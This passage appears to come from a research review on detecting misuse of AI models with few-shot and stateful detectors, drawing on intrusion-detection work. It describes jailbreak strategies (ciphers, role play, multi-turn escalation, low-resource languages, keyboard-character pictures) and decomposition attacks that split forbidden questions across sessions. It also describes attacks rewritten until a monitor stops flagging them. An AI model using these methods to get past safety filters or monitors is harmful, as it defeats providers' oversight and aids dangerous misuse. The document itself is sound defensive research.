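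In the harder version of the test, the detector had to name the type of attack, and the trained triplet network helped little. With ten samples per attack on CICIDS2017, it scored 0.876, while a neighbour vote on the original traffic features, with no neural network, scored 0.883. The network scored higher only with 40 or more samples per attack. On Lycos2017, which has more classes and more features, it led at every sample size, but by three points at most. These results are a reason for a provider to try the plain neighbour vote first.

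### Errors in the recordings

The CICIDS2017 dataset contains mistakes that affect every study that uses it. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reports errors in how its creators generated the traffic, grouped packets into flows, calculated the features and assigned the labels. Correcting these errors changed more than a fifth of the data. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood et al., 2024) describes broader design flaws, such as attack traffic with too little variety. If every example of an attack comes from one tool with one setting, five samples may well be enough to recognise the rest, but that result would not carry over to a more varied attack.

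Lycos2017 corrects many of the errors in CICIDS2017 but uses the same packet recordings, so good results on both do not independently confirm that a detection method works.

Attacks are also far too common in these datasets, which inflates precision and F1. They make up about 10% of the CICIDS2017 data that Wilkie and colleagues used and 25% of Lycos2017. The triplet network's precision on Lycos2017 attacks is about 99.5% in the test, but would fall to 6% if attacks were only one in 10,000 records.

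### Moving to another network

A detector can learn patterns specific to one network along with the attacks, and then fail on other networks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured this with CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. The two datasets are similar, since they share features and attack types and their creators used largely the same attack tools. Performance still dropped sharply when ordinary classifiers trained on one dataset were tested on the other. In one such test, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) found 68% of the attacks, and AdaBoost (a combination of many simple rules) found 37%. Precision held up fairly well in detectors trained on the 2017 data but fell markedly in those trained on the 2018 data.

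The loss can be larger when the datasets have less in common. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest trained and tested on the same dataset classified 95.1% of cases correctly on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. When it was trained on either dataset and tested on the other, it classified fewer than 40% correctly. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes earlier work with similar findings, in which four classifiers that were nearly perfect on one dataset did no better than chance on three variants of it, and models for industrial devices lost up to 30 points of macro F1.

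These tests all used conventional detectors, which apply what they learned on the old network without adapting to the new one. A few-shot detector's performance might drop less, because it would receive a few labelled attacks from the new network and could calculate its benign prototype from local traffic. But its encoder would still have learned from the old network which differences between flows matter. A simple experiment would be to train an encoder on one dataset, give it five samples of each attack from an unrelated one, and test it there.

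AI providers can avoid part of this problem by training a detector on their own logs. But a provider's traffic changes when it releases a new model or attracts a new kind of customer. A detector trained on chat users, for example, may not work for companies that send requests from software. The full problem would remain for an encoder trained on public datasets or on misuse campaigns recorded by another provider.

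### Sommer and Paxson's objections

Researchers doubted machine learning for intrusion detection long before few-shot detectors appeared. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few working intrusion detection systems used machine learning when it had succeeded in many other areas. Most of their reasons also apply to model-access logs, though to varying degrees.

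"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argues that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen before than at finding something new. This is a serious objection to anomaly detectors, but it supports few-shot detection, which looks for accounts similar to those already known for misuse and leaves the discovery of new campaigns to other methods.

Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that a bad product recommendation does an online shop almost no harm, while a false alarm in intrusion detection takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. An AI provider that suspends a customer by mistake may break that customer's product. But it has milder options, such as a closer automated check of the flagged account, so it can tolerate more false alarms at the first stage than an analyst who must investigate each one.

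Another objection is that operators need to know what an alarm means, and learning only that traffic is unusual doesn't help them much. This problem is probably less serious for model logs with stored prompts, because an investigator can read what the user asked for. It is just as serious when only token counts and timestamps remain. Reading a prompt also doesn't show whether the user had permission to do what they were asking about.

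Network traffic varies widely, even within one organisation, which makes it hard to define what is normal. Model use likely varies even more. One account may translate novels while another sends 50,000 nearly identical requests to sort invoices, and both are ordinary customers. Sommer and Paxson suggested combining data over longer periods to smooth out the variation. A provider could do the same by averaging over an account's history, but this could hide a few harmful requests among many harmless ones.

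Finally, they considered sound evaluation especially difficult, because organisations won't publish the private information in real traffic, and simulated traffic leaves out much of what happens on a real network. Conversations with an AI model are at least as private. Intrusion researchers do have public datasets, though flawed ones, but there seem to be none for AI misuse campaigns.

### Attacks in web requests

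Each record in a web server's log describes one request, with a sender, a time and some text the sender supplied. In an injection attack, that text contains commands. For example, an attacker might type a fragment of database code into an online shop's search box, and a badly written website would run it.

Aharon, Dubin and colleagues (2024), in *A Classification-by-Retrieval Framework for Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, built a detector for such requests. They first trained a small language model on about 1.06 million normal requests to popular websites. The detector uses this model to turn requests into embeddings, and keeps an index of normal requests for each endpoint (each address and type of action in the web application). It flags a new request if even the most similar stored requests for the same endpoint are too far away. By "few-shot" they mean that the detector needs few examples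 of normal requests. It needs no examples of attacks to build its index, so it is an anomaly detector in the sense used here.

The main test used CSIC 2010, a dataset of requests to a Spanish online shop. The detector reached an F1 of 0.971, with 99.5% recall and 95.4% precision. Eleven of the 12 standard anomaly detectors in the comparison scored between 0.92 and 0.96, so the improvement was modest. The detector was also trained on 36,000 normal requests, so this was not a few-shot test. Its alarm thresholds were chosen by F1, which can't be calculated without labelled attacks.

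The test data contained 36,000 normal requests and 25,000 anomalous ones. Given that mix, the reported precision and recall imply that the detector flagged roughly 3% of normal requests. This figure is approximate because the scores are averages over endpoints. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.3% of the detector's alarms would be for real attacks.

*MINES* (2025) instead infers rules that always hold in normal operation and that link requests to the application's database, to other requests and to the environment in which the application runs. One such rule might be that only the account that placed an order can cancel it. On two test applications, *MINES* raised no false alarms and caught 94.8% and 91.7% of attacks. It caught all the simulated attacks but only about 90% of those in a second set, which the paper treats as closer to real attacks. A provider could write similar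 rules for some of its metadata, such as which access keys belong to which account, but it is hard to think of a rule that every legitimate prompt obeys.

### Four examples and a language model

A general-purpose language model can also check the log for attacks. *Sample-Efficient LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Web Server Logs with Forensically Explainable Reasoning* (Kneip, Le-Khac and Nguyen-Le, 2026) introduced CEF-Log, which puts four worked examples into the model's prompt. Each example shows a request, its correct label and an expert's reasoning in five steps: examine the address, then the parameters, then the headers, compare them with known attack patterns, and consider innocent explanations. The model then applies the same steps to new requests.

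The abstract gives an F1 of 0.99 on CSIC 2010, but the detailed results give 0.98 in the main comparison and 0.97 in another.

| Method | Labelled examples | F1 on CSIC 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no examples | 0 | 0.73 |
| Language model, plain examples | 10 | 0.86 |
| Language model, plain examples | 40 | 0.98 |
| CEF-Log | 4 | 0.98 |
| Random forest trained from scratch | 40 | 0.67 |

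Without any examples, the language model already had a precision of 0.99 and found 59% of the attacks. It had evidently learned about injection attacks from its original training data, and the prompt includes an instruction to use that knowledge for attacks the examples don't cover. The random forest had no such training, and 40 examples did not make up for that. The result shows that four good examples can help a model apply its earlier training to a familiar kind of attack, but not that a model can learn an unfamiliar kind from four examples, which is what a provider would need for a new misuse campaign. CSIC 2010 itself may also have been in the language model's training data, since it has been public for many years.

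Kneip and colleagues ran each test on 100 requests, half of them attacks, and repeated it with five different samples. Each test therefore covered at most 250 normal requests. Even if there were no false alarms, that would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Their second, more realistic dataset comes mainly from the website of a volunteer fire department, which had attracted thousands of real attacks, and includes some artificial sequences of several steps. CEF-Log found every attack, with an average precision of 0.93. In three of the five samples, accuracy was 95% and precision 90%, which implies that it flagged about 9% of harmless requests. This is one of the few tests in which the examples seem to come from one site and the traffic from another, and CEF-Log raised many more false alarms on this dataset. Kneip and colleagues attribute the errors to kinds of normal traffic that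 did not appear in the CSIC 2010 examples. The same could happen with a detector for AI access logs, where ordinary use is far more varied than on a fire department's website.

### When the log itself changes

Log detectors must also handle software updates. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on using language models for log analysis and lists changing formats and scarce labels among the main difficulties. *LLM meets ML* (Hadadi, Xu and colleagues) measures the effect of such changes on logs that record a program's internal events. When the data-processing program Spark moved from version 2 to version 3, its developers changed 24% of the statements that write to the log.

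LightAD, a detector that uses simple machine learning models, had an F1 of 0.968 when it trained and ran on Spark 2. On Spark 3, its F1 fell to 0.829. FlexLog, which Hadadi and colleagues developed by combining simple models with a language model, fell less, from 0.984 to 0.892. After a similar update to another program, Hadoop, both detectors lost less than 0.02. The loss from an update can therefore be small, but an operator can't know its size in advance.

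Hadadi and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar attacks are closer to the provider's problem. They trained detectors on records of the requests that programs make to the operating system, leaving one type of attack out of the training data each time. LightAD's F1 fell from 0.817 to an average of 0.677, and FlexLog's from 0.791 to 0.704. When they reduced the training data to 50 records, every detector scored below 0.60. Those records contained both normal activity and attacks, so this test differs from having 50 examples of one new attack. Still, CEF-Log needed only four examples, probably because a language model has learned much more about web attacks than about anomalies in operating system records.

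Hadadi and colleagues also removed test records that had already appeared in the training data. Earlier researchers had found such duplicates in several popular log datasets, and detectors did considerably worse once these were removed. Model logs also contain many duplicates, because companies send the same template thousands of times. Splitting such a log at random will probably put copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Splitting it by campaign and customer would be safer.

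A provider's updates can change its logs even when customers behave as before. For instance, if a new model divides text into tokens differently, token counts change. A prototype that includes token counts would then be out of date, and the provider would have to recalculate it from stored prompts or find new examples.

### Malformed requests and valid ones

Detectors get good results on web attacks largely because these attacks, unlike misuse prompts, can be recognised from a single request without knowing anything about the sender. A web application expects a particular kind of input in each field, such as a number for the quantity of an item, so database code in that field is wrong no matter who sent it or why.

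A language model accepts any text. If one of the five accounts in the original example asks which network ports a piece of industrial software uses, the request is valid and common, and an engineer who maintains the software might send the same words. Identical prompts have identical embeddings, so no encoder can separate them, however many labelled examples it has. The detector needs information from outside the prompt, such as the account's other questions or similarities between accounts.

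The tests on web requests show signs of this problem. CSIC 2010 includes some requests that are anomalous but not attacks, such as a form with an invalid national identity number. When Aharon and colleagues plotted embeddings of the requests, most of the anomalous ones that overlapped with normal requests were of this kind and contained no malicious code. Misuse prompts are probably even harder to distinguish from normal ones, because they may contain nothing invalid.

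Some jailbreaks resemble injection attacks because the prompt looks strange on its own, for example when it disguises a request with an unusual encoding or adds long strings of meaningless characters. Methods from web security may work quite well on these prompts, at least until attackers find less conspicuous ones.

Login attempts are a better comparison for the rest, because each attempt can be valid while the overall pattern is suspicious. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) described 75 situations of this kind to several language models and compared the best one, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, with two conventional tools. Llama missed 11.8% of the anomalous situations. Wazuh, which applies fixed rules, missed 68.6%, and the statistical detector in OpenSearch missed 74.5%. In 20 borderline cases, Llama missed 20% of the anomalies, Wazuh missed 80%, and OpenSearch missed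 85%.

The percentages imply that 51 of the 75 situations were anomalous, and that Llama wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal ones, or about 8%. That rate is too high for a first search through a million accounts, but might be acceptable for checking accounts that another detector has already flagged. Henshaw and Karmakar also gave the model a written description of each situation and a list of seven kinds of behaviour to look for. A provider would first have to work out which of its many millions of requests belong to the same situation.

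## Tests that teach a prompt filter a new attack from a few examples

Many AI services run a prompt filter, a program that reads each request before the main model answers and blocks it if it looks harmful. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past both the filter and the model's own training to refuse. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well filters can learn a new kind of jailbreak from a few examples. This seems to be the closest work so far to few-shot intrusion detection on AI inputs. The filters often learn quickly, but the tests judge one request or conversation at a time, and most measure false alarms only roughly.

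### One example and a thousand variants

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no filter will stop every jailbreak, and asked whether a company can block a whole class of them after seeing one. They used six known attack strategies: having a language model rewrite a request until it works, hiding the request inside a task such as completing some code, telling the model to relax its rules, filling the prompt with invented examples of the model complying, approaching the forbidden topic over several turns, and writing the request in a cipher. They also altered each strategy, for example by changing the cipher, and kept the altered versions for testing. Their filter, Llama Guard 2, protected GPT-4o and two small open models, all of which are now old.

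For each strategy, a language model wrote about 1,000 variants of the observed examples. It first summarised how the example worked and then applied the same approach to other harmful goals. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants:

- Fine-tuning trains the filter on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, much like the signatures in older intrusion detectors.
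- A simple classifier learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless prompts.
- The filter receives, with each new prompt, the five most similar known attacks or variants as examples.
- A language model writes a reminder of the rules, which the system adds to the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies (more than 240-fold) and by 93.6% on the altered ones (more than 15-fold). Text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies but did much worse on the altered ones, as expected of signatures. An attack succeeds only if it passes the filter and the protected model then gives a harmful answer. Some attacks therefore fail because the model refuses, so these figures are not detection rates.

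The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real questions to ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been before training, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly in the test. However, they calibrated the threshold on only about 6,000 harmless prompts. Zero false alarms on 6,000 prompts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.05%, while the earlier example of a million accounts needed a rate of 0.009%. Automatic screening had also removed inappropriate prompts from the collection, and probably some of the borderline requests that filters most easily mistake for attacks.

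### Why the variants matter

When the fine-tuned filter was trained only on copies of the observed examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the original and altered strategies. Training it on 1,000 generated variants per strategy reduced this to about 1.3%. The choice of model used to generate the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) lowered the success rate by about 40%, but the rate did not fall steadily with model size.

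A likely reason is that a filter can't tell from one prompt which features make up the strategy. If the example asks for a film script about identity theft, the filter might learn to block film scripts, identity theft or a particular turn of phrase. The variants keep the script and change the crime, which rules out the particular crime as the feature to block. Even a weak generator can produce such variants, although it makes mistakes. One variant that Peng and colleagues published as a failure only asks how to build a device that warns the neighbours in an emergency. The variants also can't teach the filter that most requests for film scripts are innocent, so the harmless training prompts have to include some of those requests.

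Episodic training happens mostly before a new attack appears, whereas rapid response trains the filter afterwards, in the ordinary way, on a thousand artificial examples. Rapid response therefore doesn't need the library of past attack classes that AI providers seem to lack. The knowledge that library would have supplied comes from language models, which were trained on a lot of text about ciphers and role play.

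The method assumes that somebody has already spotted the first example. In the experiment, a slower check recognises harmful replies after the model has sent them. Peng and colleagues point out that the method suits misuse in which a single failure does little damage, because the first attacks get through.

It also assumes that the harm is visible within a single conversation. A generator that imitated the five accounts in the original example would produce another thousand innocent-looking questions about industrial software, and a filter trained on these would mostly block engineers.

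### Noticing an unfamiliar attack

A filter could also look for the first example itself. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built one for a toll-road company's customer service assistant, using a very small language model. It computes the average embedding of safe prompts and of plainly worded unsafe ones, and flags a new prompt as unfamiliar if it is far from both. The distance to class c is the Mahalanobis distance,

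d(x, c) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)),

where f(x) is the prompt's embedding, μ_c is the class average and Σ records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. In the simplest case, the formula divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 2 counts as 0.4 where prompts typically vary by 5, and as 4 where they vary by 0.5.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, with 96.8% precision. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, or 35,000 per million. The jailbreaks may also have been easier to detect than they would be in practice. The filter had trained on ordinary prompts of under 100 characters, and many jailbreaks are much longer, so it may have relied partly on length. It had also trained on more than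 17,000 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unusual text.

The filter then learned from the jailbreaks it had flagged, one prompt at a time. It reached its best detection rate after two to 38 prompts, depending on the attack, with a median of two. Llama Guard needed a median of four. Each attack's run started from a fresh copy of the filter, and the F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, so the filter had forgotten little. In a separate run, one copy learned all ten attacks in turn and caught every held-out example.

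One of the ten attacks in the test translates harmful requests into Zulu, but the test included no harmless Zulu prompts. A filter that blocked everyone who writes in Zulu would therefore have scored 100% on that attack.

### New wording and new subjects

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with this gap. The Chinese company Sangfor has used the system in its commercial filter since April 2026. Staff describe the new threat and supply at least 30 examples, compared with one to 20 in the network studies. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new style of wording, the system rewrites harmless requests in that style. If it is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless prompts ask for something legitimate on that subject, such as how to discourage gambling.

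The harmless half seems to matter a great deal. When attackers began to wrap requests in role play, Sangfor's old filter already caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts in the company's test, but it also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. The updated filter caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. For gambling, the update raised the detection rate from 42.6% to 98.9% and cut the false-alarm rate from 17.8% to 1.5%. That rate would still be far too high for a large log, but the harmless test prompts seem to resemble the harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be lower.

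An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, down from 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the prompts were weak in that language too. The updated filter scored an F1 between 92% and 97% on public versions of three of the attack styles, so it hadn't merely memorised the company's own traffic.

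Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard. It came fairly close to their own filter on the new wording styles, but its F1 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty was only 18.8%, compared with 99.0% for their updated filter. The territorial prompts looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never flagged them or learned from them. An access log would pose the same problem if a misuse campaign used ordinary language.

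Sangfor's system searches for new subjects differently. It compares each conversation with the ten most similar ones in the training data, groups those that are unusually far from their matches, and shows a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. Staff then decide whether the group is a threat, an innocent change in use or noise. Requiring their confirmation also makes it harder for attackers to feed the system misleading examples. In practice, new subjects mainly come to light when customers report them.

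A filter can also learn to detect a new threat without retraining its existing models. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) stores missed attacks in a database that the filter searches, and reached an average detection rate of 80% after 90 attack prompts. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) trains a separate small expert model for each new threat. The only existing part it updates is the program that assigns prompts to experts, so the existing experts can't get worse at detecting earlier threats.

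### A written rule in place of examples

Investigators who understand a new campaign might describe it instead of collecting examples. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that takes its rules from a written policy. The system looks up the policy passages relevant to a model's reply, and two language-model agents then argue over whether the reply breaks the rules. A third agent scores the policy breach and the practical danger, each from 1 to 3. A total of 5 or 6 means the reply is unsafe, and 4 means it is borderline.

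To test the system on new rules, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. Without any training, the system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly. gpt-oss-safeguard, a single model built to follow written policies, also got 90, and the general model it derives from got 86. A difference of four edits in 100 could easily be chance. The models' training data also presumably included a lot about Wikipedia vandalism, so the policy may have added little new information.

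In another test, a legal expert agreed with the system on 93.9% of 33 privacy and copyright cases, but the expert was reviewing the system's own reasoning and verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement. The debate also slows each decision. For the industrial software campaign, the harder problem would be writing a rule at all, because one like "asks about network ports" would also match many honest customers.

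### General models and specialised filters

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that simply asking a general language model whether a prompt was harmful worked better than five specialised filters on the market. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, both plain and disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. One of the specialised filters, LLM Guard, recognised many known jailbreaks but missed every plainly worded harmful request in nine of 11 categories, apparently because it had learned to recognise the style of jailbreaks rather than harmful content.

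*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor study, weakened that conclusion. It tested 33 systems, including newer general models. Qwen3Guard, the best specialised filter, caught 94.9% of plainly worded harmful requests and raised no false alarms. The best general models did about as well. The test had only 300 harmless prompts, so Qwen3Guard's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%.

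General models were better than specialised filters at detecting jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into jailbreak form and counted how often each system flagged them. The median false-alarm rate was 50.4% for specialised filters and 14.2% for general models.

| System | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts in jailbreak form flagged |
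|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 76.6% | 25.6% |

Newer models mostly raised fewer false alarms than their predecessors but did not catch many more attacks. Even GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate would be a problem in a large log. If only 1% of honest requests looked like jailbreaks, because of odd formatting or role play, false alarms on those requests alone would amount to about 0.125% of all honest requests, roughly 14 times the rate allowed in the million-account example. General models also had a median detection rate of only 10% on an old trick, drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters.

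Specialised filters still did clearly better than general models on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text to take over the model. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models about harm, not about injection. Asking about injection might have narrowed the gap, and so might giving the general models a few examples, which these tests did not do.

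### Five examples in the prompt

If a general model can already recognise much of this misuse, five examples in its prompt might make episodic training unnecessary, but there is little direct evidence for this. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, showing the filter five similar attacks helped less than fine-tuning it, though the method held up better on altered attacks than text patterns did. That filter was a small specialised model from 2024, and its five examples came from a pool of thousands of variants, far more than five accounts would provide. Kneip and colleagues' web-log detector improved greatly with four worked examples, but on a kind of attack that was not new to the model.

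Three other papers each contain part of the missing experiment. *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses episodic training on text, but the texts are spam, fake news and hate speech rather than requests to an AI model. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) classifies prompts by their distance to harmful and harmless prototypes, but it builds these from a fully labelled dataset and doesn't add a new class from a few examples. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) holds back one type of jailbreak at a time, but it gives the classifier no examples of that type. The classifier was nearly perfect on held-back types that resembled others in the training data. A direct comparison would give a current general model and an episodically trained encoder the same five examples of a held-back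 type, and run both on a large sample of ordinary requests.

No one has done this yet, but episodic training probably adds little when a prompt's text reveals the harm. A language model has already learned most of what the practice attacks would teach, and it can generate more examples when five are too few.

Cost is a reason not to use a general model on every request. Waibl and colleagues found that checking 1,000 replies cost $0.95 with GPT-5.2 and about one cent with Qwen3Guard running in batches. For a million accounts with 1,000 replies each, GPT-5.2 would cost $950,000 and Qwen3Guard $11,000. Including five examples in every prompt would raise the GPT-5.2 cost further. Sangfor avoids this problem by using large models to write the training data and a small one to screen the traffic.

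Episodic training may be more useful where the provider keeps no text. A language model can infer little from token counts and request times without context, and it is unclear how to write a thousand realistic variants of them. An encoder trained episodically on the metadata of earlier campaigns might do better, if the provider had enough campaigns to train it on.

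## Tests that judge a user's history instead of single prompts

A filter that checks each prompt separately can't detect a harmful task that a user has split into acceptable requests. A stateful detector, which stores a user's earlier requests and takes them into account, might. Researchers have tested several such detectors since 2025, almost entirely on simulated users. The detectors usually catch more misuse than a single-prompt filter does, but they would raise far more false alarms than a large provider could handle.

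### How a harmful task disappears into harmless requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with access to two AI models: a weak one without safeguards that runs on the attacker's own computer, and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. To avoid sending the strong model a forbidden question, the attacker has the weak model split it into innocent-looking ones, sends these to the strong model separately, and has the weak model combine the answers.

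To measure how well this works, Brown and colleagues needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and the strong model would refuse to answer. They had a language model write more dangerous versions of questions from WMDP, a public quiz on hazardous knowledge, and kept about 1% of the new versions, including 50 on biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused almost all of these and got 1% right. With splitting, the attacker got 51% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

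Real misuse can look similar. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A hobby shooter could plausibly ask all three, so even the complete list would not have shown what he intended.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a split attack as a set of requests that each pass a filter when checked alone, but whose answers together are enough to reach the forbidden goal.

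### What the detector stores

A stateful detector uses a record of earlier requests to assess each new one. The designs in these tests differ mainly in what that record contains.

| Design | What it stores | How it uses the record |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | The user's latest prompts | A language model reads them together |
| Full log | All of the prompts, in order | A language model reads them together |
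| Buffer | The most suspicious prompts, such as the top 30 | A language model reads them together |
| Capability record | A yes or no for each capability the user has obtained | A program compares it with lists of what known attacks require |
| Query bank | Embeddings of past queries, possibly from all users | A program finds the closest matches to a new query, and a language model reads them with it |

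The choice between a capability record and a buffer affects what a provider has to retain. A capability record contains no text, so a provider might be able to keep it after deleting the prompts. A buffer is more awkward because it keeps the most sensitive prompts the longest.

Intrusion detection ran into a similar problem. In a port scan, an attacker tries one port after another to see which programs answer. Each probe is an ordinary packet, so only the series is suspicious. Many anomaly detectors therefore model whole connections instead of packets, as *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes* describes. Scan detectors also count how many probes one machine sends within a set number of seconds. Some attackers responded by slowing down to stay below the limit. Some defenders then kept unusual packets in memory longer than ordinary ones, much like keeping a buffer of suspicious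 prompts.

The comparison is limited because a model-access log has no equivalent of a connection, and a user may return to a task after the provider has deleted the earlier prompts.

### Thirty suspicious prompts per user

Brown and colleagues first tested filters on single prompts. The filters had to distinguish pieces of the refused questions from pieces of the original WMDP questions, which models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf filter, had an AUC of 0.60 on split requests, little better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on 20% of the attack data and 20% of the benign data raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

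This is not few-shot detection, because a provider that has just found five accounts does not have a fifth of the campaign's prompts, let alone labelled ones. The trained filter also had difficulty recognising split requests, even though the same model wrote the attacks for both training and testing, which favoured the filter.

Next, Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts each. The trained filter scored every prompt and kept each user's 30 most suspicious, and a language model then read these together and judged the user. This raised the AUC of Llama 3, a general model with 70 billion parameters, from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained filter, which has 8 billion parameters, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79 when it judged the 30 prompts itself. The larger model is probably better at seeing how separate questions fit together, but its score still depended on the trained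 filter, which chose the prompts it read.

An AUC of 0.86 would be poor for a large log, because among a million accounts, about 140,000 benign ones would on average rank above a campaign account.

With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the buffer detector's alarms were correct. The paper lists a "false positive rate" of 81% to 87% for the same settings, but this is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of benign users the detector flagged.

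The benign users' prompts in this test all came from a quiz on hazardous knowledge. Most real customers should be easier to tell apart from attackers, though biologists and security researchers may not be.

### Reading the whole history

Today's models can read very long texts, so a provider might give one the user's entire log. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared this with judging each session alone and with reading only the messages selected as most surprising, up to 50 of them. All three methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 26 simulated attacks, each spread over 20 to 40 sessions. In a harder version, another model had rewritten the sessions to look like authorised work, trying again until the single-session judge no longer flagged them or the attempts ran out.

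| What the model reads | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Rewritten attacks caught (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 |

The single-session judge was bound to do worse on the rewritten attacks, because the rewriting targeted it. But the judge that read the full log did no better, although the log contained everything in the buffer. Even the longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window, so length limits were not the reason. In six of the rewritten attacks, the model flagged at least one session when it read the sessions separately, but did not flag the full log. Azarafrooz attributes this to the large amount of routine work around the suspicious parts.

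The test is small, and Azarafrooz warns that differences of this size could be due to chance. The buffer detector also flagged three of the 14 benign histories that were designed to look suspicious. Still, like the results of Brown and colleagues, these results suggest that selecting the right prompts matters more than reading as many as possible.

### Counting what a user has obtained

A system that uses a buffer has to predict which prompts will matter later. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) avoid this by recording what the user has obtained in every session. Experts first list harmful capabilities and note which ones each kind of attack requires. A phishing attack, for instance, might need a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's replies and marks which capabilities they supplied. Isak and Dressman leave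 out the user's words because anyone can claim to be a student or a film-maker.

The result for session j is a list of zeros and ones, vⱼ. The user's record V combines them with a logical OR:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ.

An entry in V is 1 if any session supplied that capability. Suppose one session yields a login form, (1,0,0), the next is about cooking, (0,0,0), and a third yields an email template, (0,1,0). V is then (1,1,0), which means the user has two of the three capabilities for phishing. The detector raises an alarm when V covers a chosen fraction of the capabilities listed for any one attack.

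Isak and Dressman generated attacks in two areas, phishing and building an incendiary device, with nine AI models. Splitting the task raised the attackers' success rate from 18.7% with a single prompt to 26% when the task was spread over one conversation and 37.4% when each step had a separate session. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of what the attack required.

They then compared three detectors on 336 histories. The counts below assume 168 attack histories and 168 benign ones, which is consistent with the published percentages.

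| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | Benign histories flagged (of 168) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 61.0% |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 121 | 7 | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 84.0% |

Combining sessions clearly helped, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the buffer, a difference that could easily be chance. Its false-alarm rate of about 3.6% would mean roughly 36,000 false alarms in a million accounts. The benign histories included failed attack attempts, so some of the false alarms may have flagged users a provider would want to know about.

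A larger worry is that entries are never removed from the record. Suppose an honest web developer gets a login form, an email template and hosting instructions, each in 1% of sessions and independently of the others. The chance that the record shows all three is about 25% after 100 sessions and 86% after 300. Isak and Dressman tested longer histories and the scores barely changed, but they added the extra harmless sessions to the attackers' histories. A provider would have to let old entries expire or require the entries to be related in some way, for example by naming the same target.

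Isak and Dressman compare their expert lists to signatures, because the detector can only find attacks that somebody has described in advance. Such lists might suit the second stage of an investigation, when investigators have already found the first few accounts. After reading five accounts, they could write down what the campaign was collecting and search for other users with a similar record, without training a model. Nobody seems to have tested how well a list written from five accounts covers the rest of a campaign.

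### Finding requests that share a goal

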